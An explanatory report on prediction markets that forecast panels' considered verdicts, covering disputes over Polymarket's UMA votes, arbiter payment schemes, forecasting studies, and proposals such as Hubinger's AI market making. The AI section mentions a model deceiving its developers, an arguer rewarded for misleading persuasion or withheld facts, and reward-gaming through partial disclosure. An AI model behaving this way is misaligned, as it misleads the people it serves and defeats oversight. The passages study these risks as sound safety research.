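One of them calculated that seven token holders controlled 50.3 percent of the vote and all voted yes, and so had in effect decided the outcome. But more than 99 percent of the voting power was behind yes while the vote was open. If that share held until voting closed, about 98 percent of the votes cast by everyone else were also for yes. The better objection is that smaller holders may have voted with the large ones to avoid losing their stakes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how such markets work, explains that these voters gain by agreeing with the majority, whether or not it is right. The truth is usually the easiest answer to agree on, but voters may abandon it if a large holder visibly backs something else. A near-unanimous vote is therefore weak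 evidence that the voters were all convinced.

The exchange itself can also influence the voters. A second contract was a bet on whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million in the last days of May and disclosed the sale on June 1. That day Polymarket added a note to the market page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6 percent of the voting power then went to no. The Defiant, a news site on digital finance, put the amount in dispute at $85 million. One trader complained that voters had to approve a result they might find ridiculous, because it was now in the rules.

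Devor describes similar behaviour in a $12 million market on whether Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March. The price climbed to 96.5 cents, without any fresh news, after a holder of about 10 percent of the votes announced a yes. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched sides, and the contract settled as no. Traders followed one of the judges, and the judges then followed the exchange, but neither case shows judges following the price itself.

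Many of the voters also bet. In a random sample of 50 disputes, Devor found 36 in which some voters held positions in the market they were settling, and all of those voters voted the way they had bet. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, answered that these votes were too small to change any result. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* describes a Wall Street Journal analysis that found voters with a direct stake in only about one dispute in five, but linked at least 60 percent of active voters to Polymarket accounts. Someone who sincerely thinks the answer is yes will both bet and vote that way, so a sponsor cannot tell honest voters from dishonest ones by looking at the result.

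Bettors who don't vote can still lobby. One person told the crypto news site DL News that the trick is to push arguments just as the voting starts, so that opponents post theirs too late. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's way of settling contracts is open to manipulation.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that the problem arises because the vote is final, so there is no independent check on an attacker who controls it. Corrupting a vote might lower the value of the attacker's tokens, but that loss isn't tied to what the attacker can win in a particular market. In May 2026, all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million, so half of them would have cost about $23 million, or more if buying on that scale had raised their price. Liu and colleagues propose holding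 a vote only if the stake needed to control it is at least as large as the possible gain from a false result. After the vote, anyone could post a bond and appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of those who voted wrongly. In simulations using Polymarket's records and the paper's central assumptions about the cost of checking the facts, 99 percent of the markets that met the condition needed at most about $120 each in rewards to attract enough voters.

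Their penalties depend on whether a reviewer can identify a wrong vote. A reviewer can establish when a company sold its bitcoin, but can't show in the same way that a resident was wrong to disapprove of wolves. An appeal about the wolf contract therefore has to be about how the panel reached its verdict.

### Paying judges who hold contracts

Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, accept that some judges will hold contracts and try to make honesty pay better than lying. The exchange assigns the judges, called arbiters, after trading closes. Each contract pays the fraction of a dollar equal to the share of arbiters who say yes, so one of 25 arbiters can change its value by only four cents. Each arbiter votes without seeing the other votes, and the exchange then compares her vote with another arbiter's. She earns nothing if they disagree,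 kc if both say no, and k(1 − c) if both say yes, where k is a sum of money the exchange chooses. To set c, the exchange estimates the chance that a second arbiter will say yes in two cases, when the first privately thinks yes and when the first privately thinks no, and takes the midpoint.

Suppose these chances are 80 and 30 percent, so c is 0.55. An arbiter holds 1,000 yes contracts but privately thinks the answer is no. Voting yes would add $40 to the value of her contracts. To offset this gain, k must be at least 2n/(mδ), where n is the number of contracts she holds, m is the number of arbiters and δ is the gap between the two chances. Here the minimum is 2 × 1,000/(25 × 0.5), or $160. With k at $160, voting no earns her $88 if the other arbiter agrees, or $61.60 on average. Voting yes earns her $21.60 on average. The $40 difference equals what she would gain on her contracts by lying.

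If any arbiter might hold that many contracts, the exchange needs a budget of up to 25 × $160, or $4,000, which it can raise through a trading fee. Freeman and colleagues calculate that a fee of roughly 4 percent is enough in a cautious case where the answer is perfectly clear and no arbiter supplies more than a thousandth of the money in the market. The cost rises as answers become less clear. A resident's view on wolves may be a poor guide to the neighbours' views, and if the gap were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the budget would be $20,000.

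The scheme also rewards collusion. If all the arbiters agree beforehand to say no, each is certain to earn $88, which is more than an honest arbiter can expect. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that arbiters who vote on many questions could build reputations. A wolf panel meets only once, so its members can't build reputations that way. The authority would do better to identify its traders and exclude them from the panel.

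### Safeguards for the wolf contract

The authority cannot hide that it released wolves, and most residents will know that a market favoured the release. But it can keep later prices from the panel by closing the market and taking down the price three months before the clerk draws the names. Traders then can't sell during those months, and the final price will miss any late news. To test whether judges defer to the price, the authority could pay for an extra, unofficial panel that attends the same hearings and also sees the price. If its vote is much closer to the price than the official votes are, the price is influencing judges, and any official member who knew it may have been influenced too. This test detects only strong effects, because two panels of 25 can easily differ by 25 points by chance.

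With a limit of 1,000 contracts per trader, nobody could make more than $40 by changing one panel member's vote. The limit would also have stopped the hotel owner from moving the price by 20 cents on her own. But it restricts honest traders just as much. With b at $10,000, each could raise the price from 50 cents to only 52.5, and nine would be needed to raise it to 70. The limit has failed if groups of accounts draw on the same bank account or repeatedly make the same trades within minutes of one another. It would not stop the hotel owner from lobbying, since her profit comes from her guests.

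Choosing the judges late makes them harder to lobby. If the clerk will draw three panels of 25 from a list of 20,000 adults, a lobbyist has to win over about 267 people to reach one future judge, whereas after the draw a single visit is enough. The clerk should therefore keep the names confidential and start the hearings within a few weeks. More people will decline at such short notice, especially farmers during lambing season, so the panels will be less representative. If members report visits or gifts from people who shouldn't have known their names, somebody has leaked the list.

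Each panel should publish its reasons unsigned, because signatures would let someone who had bribed a member check that the member had done what they were paid to do. Writing reasons takes time, and members may give respectable reasons in place of their real ones. It is a bad sign if the reasons mention the price, copy a trader's leaflet, or are so vague that they would fit the opposite verdict equally well.

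The Strategy dispute is a reason not to let the authority explain the contract after trading has started. The contract should name an independent reviewer, such as a retired judge, to settle doubts about its wording and hear appeals. An appeal could claim, for example, that a member secretly held contracts or that someone withheld evidence. The appellant would post a $5,000 bond and lose it if the appeal failed, and a successful appeal would lead to a new panel. The limit on contracts also discourages appeals made for profit. A trader who stood to gain $20,000 from a new verdict would appeal if she thought her chance of getting it was above 20 percent, while one who stood to gain $1,000 would need a chance above 83 percent. The reviewer should be able to return the bond when a reasonable appeal fails, since otherwise few farmers could risk appealing.

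Every appeal delays payment to all the traders, and a successful one also means paying for new hearings. If most appeals come from losing traders and fail, the bond is too small. The process is failing more seriously if a reviewer overturns verdicts because she would have decided differently. Traders will notice, and the price will become a forecast of her opinion instead of the residents'.

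## How well people have forecast the later judgments of panels, courts and evaluators

Careful hearings and safeguards are worth paying for only if traders can forecast the verdict better than the park authority could with a cheaper method, such as surveying residents today. No one has run a market quite like the wolf contract, but people have tried to forecast the decisions of grading panels and the US Supreme Court, a researcher's conclusions and the opinions of grant jurors. We can learn little about the wolf contract from a good result in one of these tests if a simple rule of thumb would have done as well, if the judge was mostly settling facts, or if the verdict came within weeks.

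### Grades for university research

Panels of British academics periodically grade university departments' research, and public funding depends partly on the grades. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (*Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, 2015) ran a two-week market on how the 2014 panels would grade 33 chemistry departments. Sixteen chemists each received points worth £30 and bet on a department's average score, which could run from 0 to 4 and was divided into eight ranges. Before trading, each also wrote down an estimate for every department. The official results came out within weeks.

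The market's forecasts had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual scores, compared with 0.80 for the average of the chemists' written estimates and 0.84 for the grades from the previous exercise in 2008. All three predicted the order of the departments about equally well. The market therefore added little to what people could have learned from the 2008 grades.

The market's scores missed by less than the written estimates, partly because of the automated market maker's opening prices. These were equal across all eight ranges, which implied a score of 2.75 for every department. More than half the departments attracted four traders or fewer, and two attracted none, so many forecasts stayed near 2.75, which happened to be close to the weaker departments' actual scores. Trading reduced the average error from about 0.39 for the opening score to about 0.24 for the final forecasts, though these were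 too low for 27 of the 31 submissions. Final prices in a thinly traded market are best compared with the opening ones, because a price that nobody moved reflects only what the sponsor assumed.

The chemists also seem to have overlooked how the panels would get their evidence. Departments could choose which staff to enter, and those that left more people out tended to score higher than the chemists' written estimates. Traders in the wolf contract could make a similar mistake if they forecast what residents think of wolves without considering which witnesses the panel will hear.

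A follow-up project ran six markets at three universities on the grades of 170 individual papers and other research outputs. The official panels keep those grades secret, so the researchers used the verdicts of mock panels convened by the departments. *Can prediction markets be used to help assess research quality?* (Thomson, 2022) reports that the markets matched the mock panels with over 70 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.48. The accuracy figure means little unless we know how common each grade was. If the mock panels gave 70 percent of outputs the same grade, guessing that grade every time would have been 70 percent accurate.

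The markets also took a lot of time. The typical participant spent an hour and 50 minutes, or about 50 minutes of staff time per paper, and some universities doubted that this was an efficient alternative to a small panel. Thomson suggests sorting the papers with a machine-learning model first, running markets only on the middling ones, and sending a paper to a panel when the market and the model give different results.

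Research quality is a question of value, but academics have settled habits for judging it. *Judging a book by its cover* (2023) examines how much the official grade reflects the journal's prestige, and mentions old rumours that panels might use lists of top journals. If they do, forecasting a grade may take little more than knowing where a paper appeared, whereas residents judging a question about wolves have no such list to use. Munafo and colleagues also considered a market on philosophy departments, where opinions about quality may be less settled, but could not recruit any traders.

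### Judges with a track record

The US Supreme Court decides several dozen cases a year and publishes the justices' votes and reasons, so forecasters can study them closely. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) analysed an online contest in which 7,284 people predicted the justices' votes in 425 cases between 2011 and 2017. First prize ranged from a golden gavel to $10,000.

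The court usually takes a case to correct a lower court, so someone who always guessed "reverse" would have been right 64.6 percent of the time. The majority prediction of the players was right 66.4 percent of the time, or in about eight more cases over six years.

Players' past accuracy was much more informative than their numbers. Following the player with the best record so far, among those who had predicted at least five cases, gave the correct outcome 72.8 percent of the time. Katz and colleagues then tried 277,201 ways of selecting and weighting players, each using only what was known before the decision. On average, these methods were right about 74 percent of the time, and the best was right 80.8 percent of the time. The average is the safer guide for a sponsor, because nobody could have been sure beforehand which method would do best.

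A market gives more weight to successful forecasters without anyone designing a formula, because they win money and can place larger bets, but this takes many verdicts. If the park authority runs only the wolf contract, its traders will have no record of forecasting residents' verdicts, and the price may be closer to the players' simple majority than to the weighted forecasts. Ten audited verdicts a year would give good traders a chance to stand out.

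Supreme Court cases involve values, but the players had seen the same justices apply their values many times before. They could also revise their predictions until the decision, which usually came well after the oral argument.

Forecasters have also done well at predicting the conclusions of a judge who investigates before deciding. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (Lagerros, Gooen and colleagues, 2019) used ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, such as that Britain's laws favoured industry more than the Continent's did, plus one about the reliability of the whole book. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in books, spent three minutes on each, estimating how credible she would find it after proper research. Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of work. She drew claims at random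 and got through eight in six hours.

On a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect, the forecasters' average prediction scored −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70 percent chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own quick estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5 percent chance. The forecasters apparently knew better than she did what she would conclude from her research. A second group, recruited from an online platform for casual work, also scored about −4, but its members worked under several disadvantages.

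A three-minute guess is an easy baseline to beat, and a logarithmic score heavily penalizes overconfidence. A more serious problem is that Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their predictions removed, before reaching her conclusions. A forecaster who found a persuasive source could therefore influence the verdict they were predicting. She could have separated prediction from influence by researching half the claims without seeing this material. When she later saw the predictions, she did not change any of her conclusions.

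Lagerros and colleagues estimated that the forecasts cost 20 percent more than asking the evaluator directly. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, so two or three good forecasters per question might have been nearly as accurate and much cheaper. The claims were mostly factual, and the wait for her judgment was short.

Traders may predict a judge's ratings badly even when they have access to his record. In Kleros's market on Clément Lesaege's film ratings, guessing 50 for every film would have been more accurate than the prices, and the traders also got the order of the films wrong. According to Kleros, the market placed the five films he watched an average of 2.4 places from where he did. That is the largest average error possible with five films, and a random order would average 1.6. The way Kleros chose the films made a bad result more likely, but Lesaege's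 past ratings were public, and a chatbot with information about his tastes was off by an average of only 0.6 places.

### Jurors who disagree

In a trial of the Deep Funding scheme in late 2025, traders bet over $10,000 on how expert jurors would compare the worth of 45 open-source software projects. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports as good news that, of ten traders who received a subsidy, five made a profit and three made a small loss. But a trader can profit by being less wrong than the opening price, so these results do not show how accurate the final prices were. The organisers put in about $44,000 to support trading and got back about $38,000, a net cost of roughly $6,000.

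Even an ideal forecaster would often have been wrong about a single juror's choice. Allan Niemerg, who rebuilt the jurors' voting app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors disagreed 40 percent of the time about which of two projects should rank higher. If a share m of jurors prefer the more popular project, two randomly chosen jurors will disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), which is 40 percent when m is about 72 percent. A forecaster who knew how jurors divide on every pair could therefore predict one juror's choice at most 72 percent of the time. A score of 66 percent would be respectable with judges like these, but it would be poor if the judges nearly always agreed.

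Jurors were even less reliable with numbers. When comparing two projects, they typically said the better one was worth five times as much as the other, but their comparisons taken together implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror called a project 999 times as valuable as another, and that project ended up with about a quarter of all the funding when the organisers reconciled the comparisons.

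In the next round, the organisers made part of the market harder to check. An AI system set the opening prices for the software that each project depends on. The app then showed the projects' maintainers the same figures, already filled in, and asked them to correct any they disagreed with. They changed perhaps four to seven entries in a list of dozens. For the rest, the opening price and the verdict will match whether or not anyone thought about them. Giving some maintainers a blank form would show how much of the agreement reflects their own judgment.

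An experiment with play money attracted too little trading. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes markets on which projects would receive the most and the least from a fund that rewards past work. Prices in the market for the best-funded projects pointed clearly to an outcome in only four cases, and they were right in two. Many prices didn't move even after the fund had announced its allocations, when anyone could have made a guaranteed profit.

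### Forecasting a change of mind

None of these judges were ordinary people who had just spent several days listening to witnesses. Nobody appears to have published a market or other human forecast of the result of a deliberative poll or citizens' assembly.

Forecasters would sometimes find it hard to do better than predicting that opinion won't change. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that among members who took a side, support for finishing was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after they had studied the arguments and 59.2 percent after three days of deliberation. A forecast of no change would have missed by about two points. The paper's simulations, in which AI models played the panel members and debated, missed by 10 to 29 points.

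*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports a similar result for five older models that played the American voters from the 2019 deliberative poll. After deliberating, the real voters' answers about the other party were 0.21 points less hostile on a ten-point scale. A forecast of no change would have been closer to the real shift than any of the five models was. Both studies had the models act as participants, which is a different task from asking a well-informed forecaster how the participants will answer.

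Present opinion can also be a very poor guide to opinion after deliberation, as it was in the Texas polls on renewable energy. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI systems' influence on users with the effects of deliberation, notes that substantial shifts in average opinion are not unusual. A fair test of a market therefore needs a range of questions, including some on which people change their minds.

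It also needs a careful definition of present opinion. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* describes a Danish deliberative poll in 2000 on joining the euro. Support rose from 45 to 56 percent, but opposition also rose, from 37 to 43 percent, because almost everyone who had been undecided took a side. Among people with an opinion, support rose only from 55 to 57 percent. Under the wolf contract's rule, which counts an abstention as half a yes, it would have risen from 54 to 56.5 percent. A market that forecast 56 percent would seem much more accurate than present opinion if that were measured as 45 percent, but only slightly more accurate if it were measured as 54 or 55 percent.

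The central part of the proposal is therefore untested. We don't know whether traders can predict, years ahead, how hearings will change people's minds about a question of value, or whether their predictions would be better than a survey taken today.

### Checking prices against audited verdicts

A sponsor that audits questions at random can collect its own evidence of how well prices forecast verdicts. Suppose the park authority has real verdicts on 40 questions for which a contract paying a dollar or nothing closed near 70 cents, after any correction for the wait. If the prices are right, about 28 verdicts should be yes, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 2.9, and the count will be between 22 and 33 about 96 percent of the time. The prices were probably too high if 21 or fewer verdicts are yes, and probably too low if 34 or more are.

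A count inside the range is only weak evidence that the prices are accurate. If contracts priced at 70 cents pay off only 60 percent of the time, the count will still fall inside the range about four times in five. The authority would need about 170 verdicts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point error. If it audits one question in ten, it would have to run about 1,700 markets to get that many.

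The authority can pool questions with different prices. If Y is the number of yes verdicts and the prices are p₁, p₂ and so on, it calculates

z = (Y − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p)).

A value above 2 or below −2 would be unusual if the prices were right. But overpricing on some questions can cancel out underpricing on others, so the analysis should also test cheap and expensive contracts separately.

Both calculations assume the verdicts are independent. If eight panels judge five questions each, a panel that happens to trust officials may say yes to all five. With a correlation of 0.2 between verdicts from the same panel, the range for 40 questions widens to roughly 20 to 36.

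Prices can pass this check and still be useless. Suppose residents approve 70 percent of the authority's projects, and every contract trades at 70 cents. The prices are perfectly calibrated, but they can't help the authority choose between two projects. Their average Brier score is 0.21. If traders could divide the projects into one half with a 90 percent chance of approval and another with a 50 percent chance, the score would improve to 0.17. The authority should therefore compare the market's score with the score from always forecasting the usual approval rate.

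Market prices are easiest to compare with an ordinary survey when contracts pay the share of the panel who say yes. The authority surveys residents before trading opens, then checks whether the survey or the price came closer to the panel's vote. If the two were equally accurate, the price would come closer on about 20 of 40 questions. Coming closer on 27 would be fairly good evidence for the market, because luck would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 4 percent of the time.

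The authority can also test whether traders foresee the effect of the hearings. For each question, it subtracts the survey result from the price to get the change traders expected, and from the panel's vote to get the change that happened. If traders understand deliberation, these two differences should be correlated across questions. However, they will be somewhat correlated even if traders know nothing, because a survey result that is too low by chance makes both differences too large. The authority can remove this false correlation by randomly splitting the survey sample in half and using a different half for each subtraction.

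Running a second panel on some of the same questions shows how accurate any forecast could be. If two independent panels' yes shares typically differ by 8.5 points, a perfect forecast of the average panel would still miss each panel's share by about 6 points, because the error would include chance variation from only one panel, not two. A market price that typically misses by 8 points predicts the first panel's result slightly better than a second panel would, and is far cheaper. If the price typically misses by 15, the authority would learn more from the second panel.

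A referendum could not replace the second panel. Policy Exchange's *Citizens’ Assemblies* (2025), a critical report from a British think tank, argues that assemblies are poor predictors of later popular votes. A market could therefore forecast a panel's judgment well and a referendum's result poorly, or the reverse.

All of these checks should use prices from before the hearings. If somebody leaks a verdict, the last price before the announcement will look very accurate, but it won't have helped anyone who had to decide earlier. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado in the hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize.

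A sponsor could start testing the central claim by opening a small market on a deliberative poll that somebody else is already organising, then comparing the closing price with the participants' answers before and after they deliberate. This would not require a five-year wait or paying for hearings. Twenty or thirty policy questions from one weekend would not be independent, but they would give the first direct evidence on whether traders can foresee how deliberation changes minds. The sponsor could try longer waits once the market had forecast more accurately than the survey over a few months.

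## Training AI systems to predict considered judgments

AI developers commonly train a language model by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding it for the answers they like. If the raters spend a minute on each answer, the model learns to give answers that please people at first glance. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a video lecture that looks useful at first but turns out, after hours of checking, to be full of errors. A student would want recommendations based on the judgment people reach after checking.

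A developer could instead reward the model for predicting what a person will think after deliberating. People would have to deliberate only on the training questions, and the model would predict their judgments on the rest. Similarly, when a random audit selects which market questions get a verdict, the price is used in place of a verdict on the others. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* described an agent that takes whichever action would get the most approval after slow judgment.

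### A predictor and an arguer

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the researcher Evan Hubinger proposed training two models together, a predictor and an arguer.

1. The predictor estimates what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure.
2. The arguer writes something meant to shift that estimate as far as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and estimates again. The models repeat these steps until the estimate stops moving or they reach a limit.
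4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final answer.
5. Training rewards the predictor for being close to that answer in every round. It rewards the arguer for how far each argument moved the estimate.

The developer then keeps the predictor and discards the arguer.

Suppose a resident will be asked whether it was right to release wolves, and will answer with a percentage. The exchange might go like this.

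| Round | Argument | Prediction | Arguer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 40% | None |
| 1 | Farms with electric fences lost almost no sheep | 75% | 35 |
| 2 | Only one farm in five has such a fence | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | The authority has set aside money to fence the others | 65% | 15 |
| 4 | Fencing will take two years | 64% | 1 |

The resident reads the four arguments and answers 66 percent. The first prediction was 26 points off and the last was two points off, so training pushes the predictor to start closer to where such exchanges end. If training worked perfectly, the predictor would predict 66 percent from the start, and no argument would change its prediction. For questions that need more than a percentage, the predictor can assign probabilities to whole written answers.

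Hubinger got the idea from a market that traders can manipulate. Suppose a contract with a $1 payout costs 40 cents, and a trader can raise the chance of that payout to 75 percent. If she buys before acting, she gains 35 cents a contract on average. If the price stays stable even though traders are free to do this, it must already account for anything they could do. Traders who lobby the panel threaten the wolf contract, but in Hubinger's proposal the lobbying is part of the design. It consists of arguments, and the predictor has to learn what judgments they lead to.

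The arguer must care only about the current round. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind, but Paul Christiano gave up on the idea because a liar who thinks ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more payments. An arguer that wants the biggest shift now has no reason to do this. If it has records from 20 farms, it will put all the favourable ones into one argument and all the unfavourable ones into the next. Hubinger would also let the arguer question a stored copy of whichever version wrote the previous argument, and inspect that copy's internal workings, so that it could gain by exposing a lie.

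### A settled view can be wrong

People can stop changing their minds without being right. Ofer, a commenter on Hubinger's post, imagined a first argument that persuades the reader to adopt an extreme view and to read no further. For example, a resident might believe a warning that the remaining pages are hotel owners' propaganda. No later argument could then change her mind, so the prediction would be stable. Hubinger accepted that some bad arguments may convince people more than any good ones, even after they have heard every reply. He thought his scheme would probably still do better than debate, in which two models defend rival answers before a human judge, because an arguer in his scheme can raise any position, not just one of two.

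Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought debate would let people judge much harder questions. Suppose the judge needs the sum of 1,024 numbers but can check only one addition of two numbers at a time. One side states the total and a subtotal for each half of the list. The opponent picks a subtotal to dispute, and the first side splits that half again. After ten splits they reach a single number, which the judge can check. The judge can accept the other subtotals because the opponent had an incentive to dispute any false one. Without an opponent, the judge would have to check all 1,023 additions.

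Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor's answers to smaller questions. The judge would accept an argument only if it gave the number in a one-number list as the sum, or added the predictor's answers for the two halves of a longer list. If the predictor were wrong about a one-number list, the arguer could profit by giving the right answer, so training would correct the predictor. Once the predictor is right about those lists, the same reasoning applies to lists of two numbers, then four, and so on up to 1,024. After that, one addition is enough to convince the judge of the total.

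Shah objected that the judge would be relying on answers nobody had checked. Early in training many of them would be wrong, and the predictor would then learn more mistakes from the judge's verdicts. Another commenter expected correct answers to spread from the simplest cases to harder ones. Shah agreed that this might happen in arithmetic, but said it is usually unclear what the simpler case would be. For the wolf question, for example, one can ask separately about sheep, deer and frightened children, but someone still has to decide how much each should count, and deciding that is no easier than answering the original question.

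Answers can also support one another in a circle. The arguer could defend 8 − 5 = 2 by quoting the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend 2 + 5 = 8 by quoting its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. A circle is harder to spot in a moral argument, such as one claiming that the sheep losses are acceptable because residents will approve of the wolves, and that residents will approve because the losses are acceptable. In a debate, the opponent can point out any circle short enough to fit in the transcript. One commenter suggested deducting points from debaters whenever they ask the judge to look further into a claim, so that anyone whose support never reaches a claim that needs no further support would lose. Hubinger thought a judge could, at least in theory, require every step to rest on a simpler one. Shah doubted that people could do this in practice.

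### Endless partial disclosure

Shah also doubted that training would settle on the truth. Suppose 620 of 1,000 flipped coins came up heads. Both models can see every coin. The person sees only the coins that the arguer reveals, one per round, and assumes that half of the others are heads, so each new coin moves her estimate of the total half a head up or down. If the predictor gave the true answer at the start and never changed it, the arguer would earn nothing. By revealing a random coin each round, the arguer prevents the predictor from knowing which way the estimate will move, and earns about half a point per round.

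If the exchange stops after ten random coins, the person will estimate about 501 heads. The predictor's best forecast is therefore about 501 too, so training would penalise it for answering 620, the true number.

Hubinger answered that a truly short-sighted arguer would not behave like this, because the trick depends on how the arguer's habits affect the predictor's expectations. A short-sighted arguer would take the predictor as given and look for the biggest shift it could cause now. Shah asked how anyone would train a model to be short-sighted in that sense, and guessed that the proposed training would fail in the coin example even with unlimited data. Hubinger acknowledged that the training would need extra constraints, and that nobody knew whether they would work. Shah considered writing a simple simulation to find out.

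Some questions take too long to settle for any training set to include them. Wei Dai imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. More than three centuries of argument have not settled the matter. If every exchange stopped after a fixed number of rounds, a prediction of the person's judgment might depend mostly on their background and temperament.

Hubinger intended training to continue until the estimate stopped changing, but he could not say what a model would do with a question that took longer to settle than any it had trained on. He expected the model to try to deceive its developers if they simply scaled up the methods of the time. He proposed the scheme as a good target for training but did not claim to know how to reach it. A developer who tries the scheme should record how many rounds the training questions took to settle, and distrust the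 predictor on questions that would probably take many more.

### What the follow-up papers tested

Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a toy version built for a 2024 course, showed that freely available language models could play both parts, but it left out the training.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test, again by prompting existing models, 16 in all. One copy of a model answered a question and gave a probability, and a second copy argued for a different probability. The exchange ended after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 20 points of one another. This standard is loose, since 45, 60 and 64 percent would count as settled. The researchers compared the accuracy of the last answer with that of the first.

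The test used five sets of questions on facts, common sense and everyday morality. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and fell in 22. The Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the question set. OpenAI's models lost an average of one point on questions about justice and gained less than three on each of the other sets. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models got worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues report that market making was up to 8 percent more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved more on a model's first answer.

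No people deliberated or read the arguments in this experiment. The researchers marked the answers against existing answer keys, and the key for one set of moral dilemmas recorded the opinions of an online community. Some of the gain may have come from giving the model extra turns to think. Jang and colleagues checked for this in their simulations of Korean citizens by running some discussions in which no AI participant could see what the others had written. For five of the six models, opinion in these groups split nearly the same way as in the groups that exchanged arguments. A test of market making needs a similar control, in which the model reconsiders its answer the same number of times without an opponent.

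Another weakness of Hubinger's scheme is that the arguer earns as much for a misleading shift as for a helpful one. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) proposes paying for improvement instead. To adapt its numerical example to wolves, suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that a wolf has reached the next valley. A report of tracks raises this to 40 percent, but learning that a large dog lives nearby lowers it to 20 percent. If a seller of information is paid immediately by the logarithmic rule, the tracks alone look worth 0.31 points to the buyer, while the tracks and the dog together look worth only 0.04, so a seller who knows both facts will keep quiet about the dog.

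In their mechanism, copies of one model take turns adding information until none of them can raise its score by adding more. The person then looks back with all the information and judges how much each piece improved her decision. Suppose the first copy mentions only the tracks, which moves the estimate from 10 to 40 percent. The second copy can then raise its score by mentioning the dog, which moves the estimate to 20 percent. If the final estimate is 20 percent, the first copy scores −0.05 points and the second scores 0.09. The first copy would have scored 0.04 by reporting both facts.

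Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, among ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs, the first copy will give information that no later copy can profitably add to, which may not be the most useful information it has. For example, the first copy will leave out an important fact about sheep losses if a later copy could easily cast doubt on it and answering the doubt would require visits to 200 farms. They hope to prove that the harm from such omissions is limited by the effort needed to defend the truth, but have not yet done so. They also built a working server on which people and programs can trade information, but they report no experiment with human deliberation.

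### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Other researchers have tried to predict people's considered judgments without using an arguer. The research organisation Ought worked on this with Evans's team, and Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the project to a plan for training fast models to predict the judgments of people who have more and more help.

Slow judgments are expensive to collect, so Evans and colleagues asked whether quick ones could replace most of them. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In one, they compared quantities, such as a blue whale's weight and 50,000 kilograms. In the other, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, and could search the web. They gave a first answer within 15 or 30 seconds and could then revise it for several minutes.

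The researchers scored each method by the average squared difference between its prediction and the person's slow answer, so lower is better. On the quantities, always guessing 50 percent scored 0.138 and the best method scored 0.098. When the training data included only about 3 percent of the slow answers, the best score was 0.112, so quick answers replaced slow ones fairly well. On the political statements, guessing 50 percent scored 0.137 and the best method scored 0.123, a smaller improvement.

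Evans and colleagues were disappointed with their data. People's slow answers were too similar to their quick ones for a model to learn how deliberation changes people's minds, and real differences between people were hard to distinguish from chance. One of the best methods ignored both the wording of the question and the identity of the person. The researchers recommended using tasks that require more research and collecting many more answers from each person.

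Language models now have far more information about such questions, but they can still be poor at imitating the people who answer them. Jang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6-sol detailed profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and had it answer survey questions as each of them. The results differed from real surveys by about 30 percentage points on average. The researchers also compared groups, such as older and younger people, to see which favoured a policy more. The simulated citizens matched the real direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons, and none of the other five models matched it in a majority.

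Simulated changes of mind may have little to do with the arguments. In an experiment by Wali and Tayyab, GPT-5.1 played American voters who became more hostile to the other party after reading a balanced policy briefing, while real voters became less hostile. Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopaedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The simulated voters became less hostile by 0.75 points on a ten-point scale, more than three times the shift among real voters after a weekend of deliberation. Tests of a predictor should include irrelevant material like this, because a good predictor should predict almost no change.

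Predicting one person's view after deliberation may be harder than predicting a panel's average. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed three large deliberative polls and found that participants changed places relative to one another. A predictor could therefore get the average right and still be wrong about many members. Only the total matters for the wolf contract, but an AI assistant that serves one person needs to predict that person's view.

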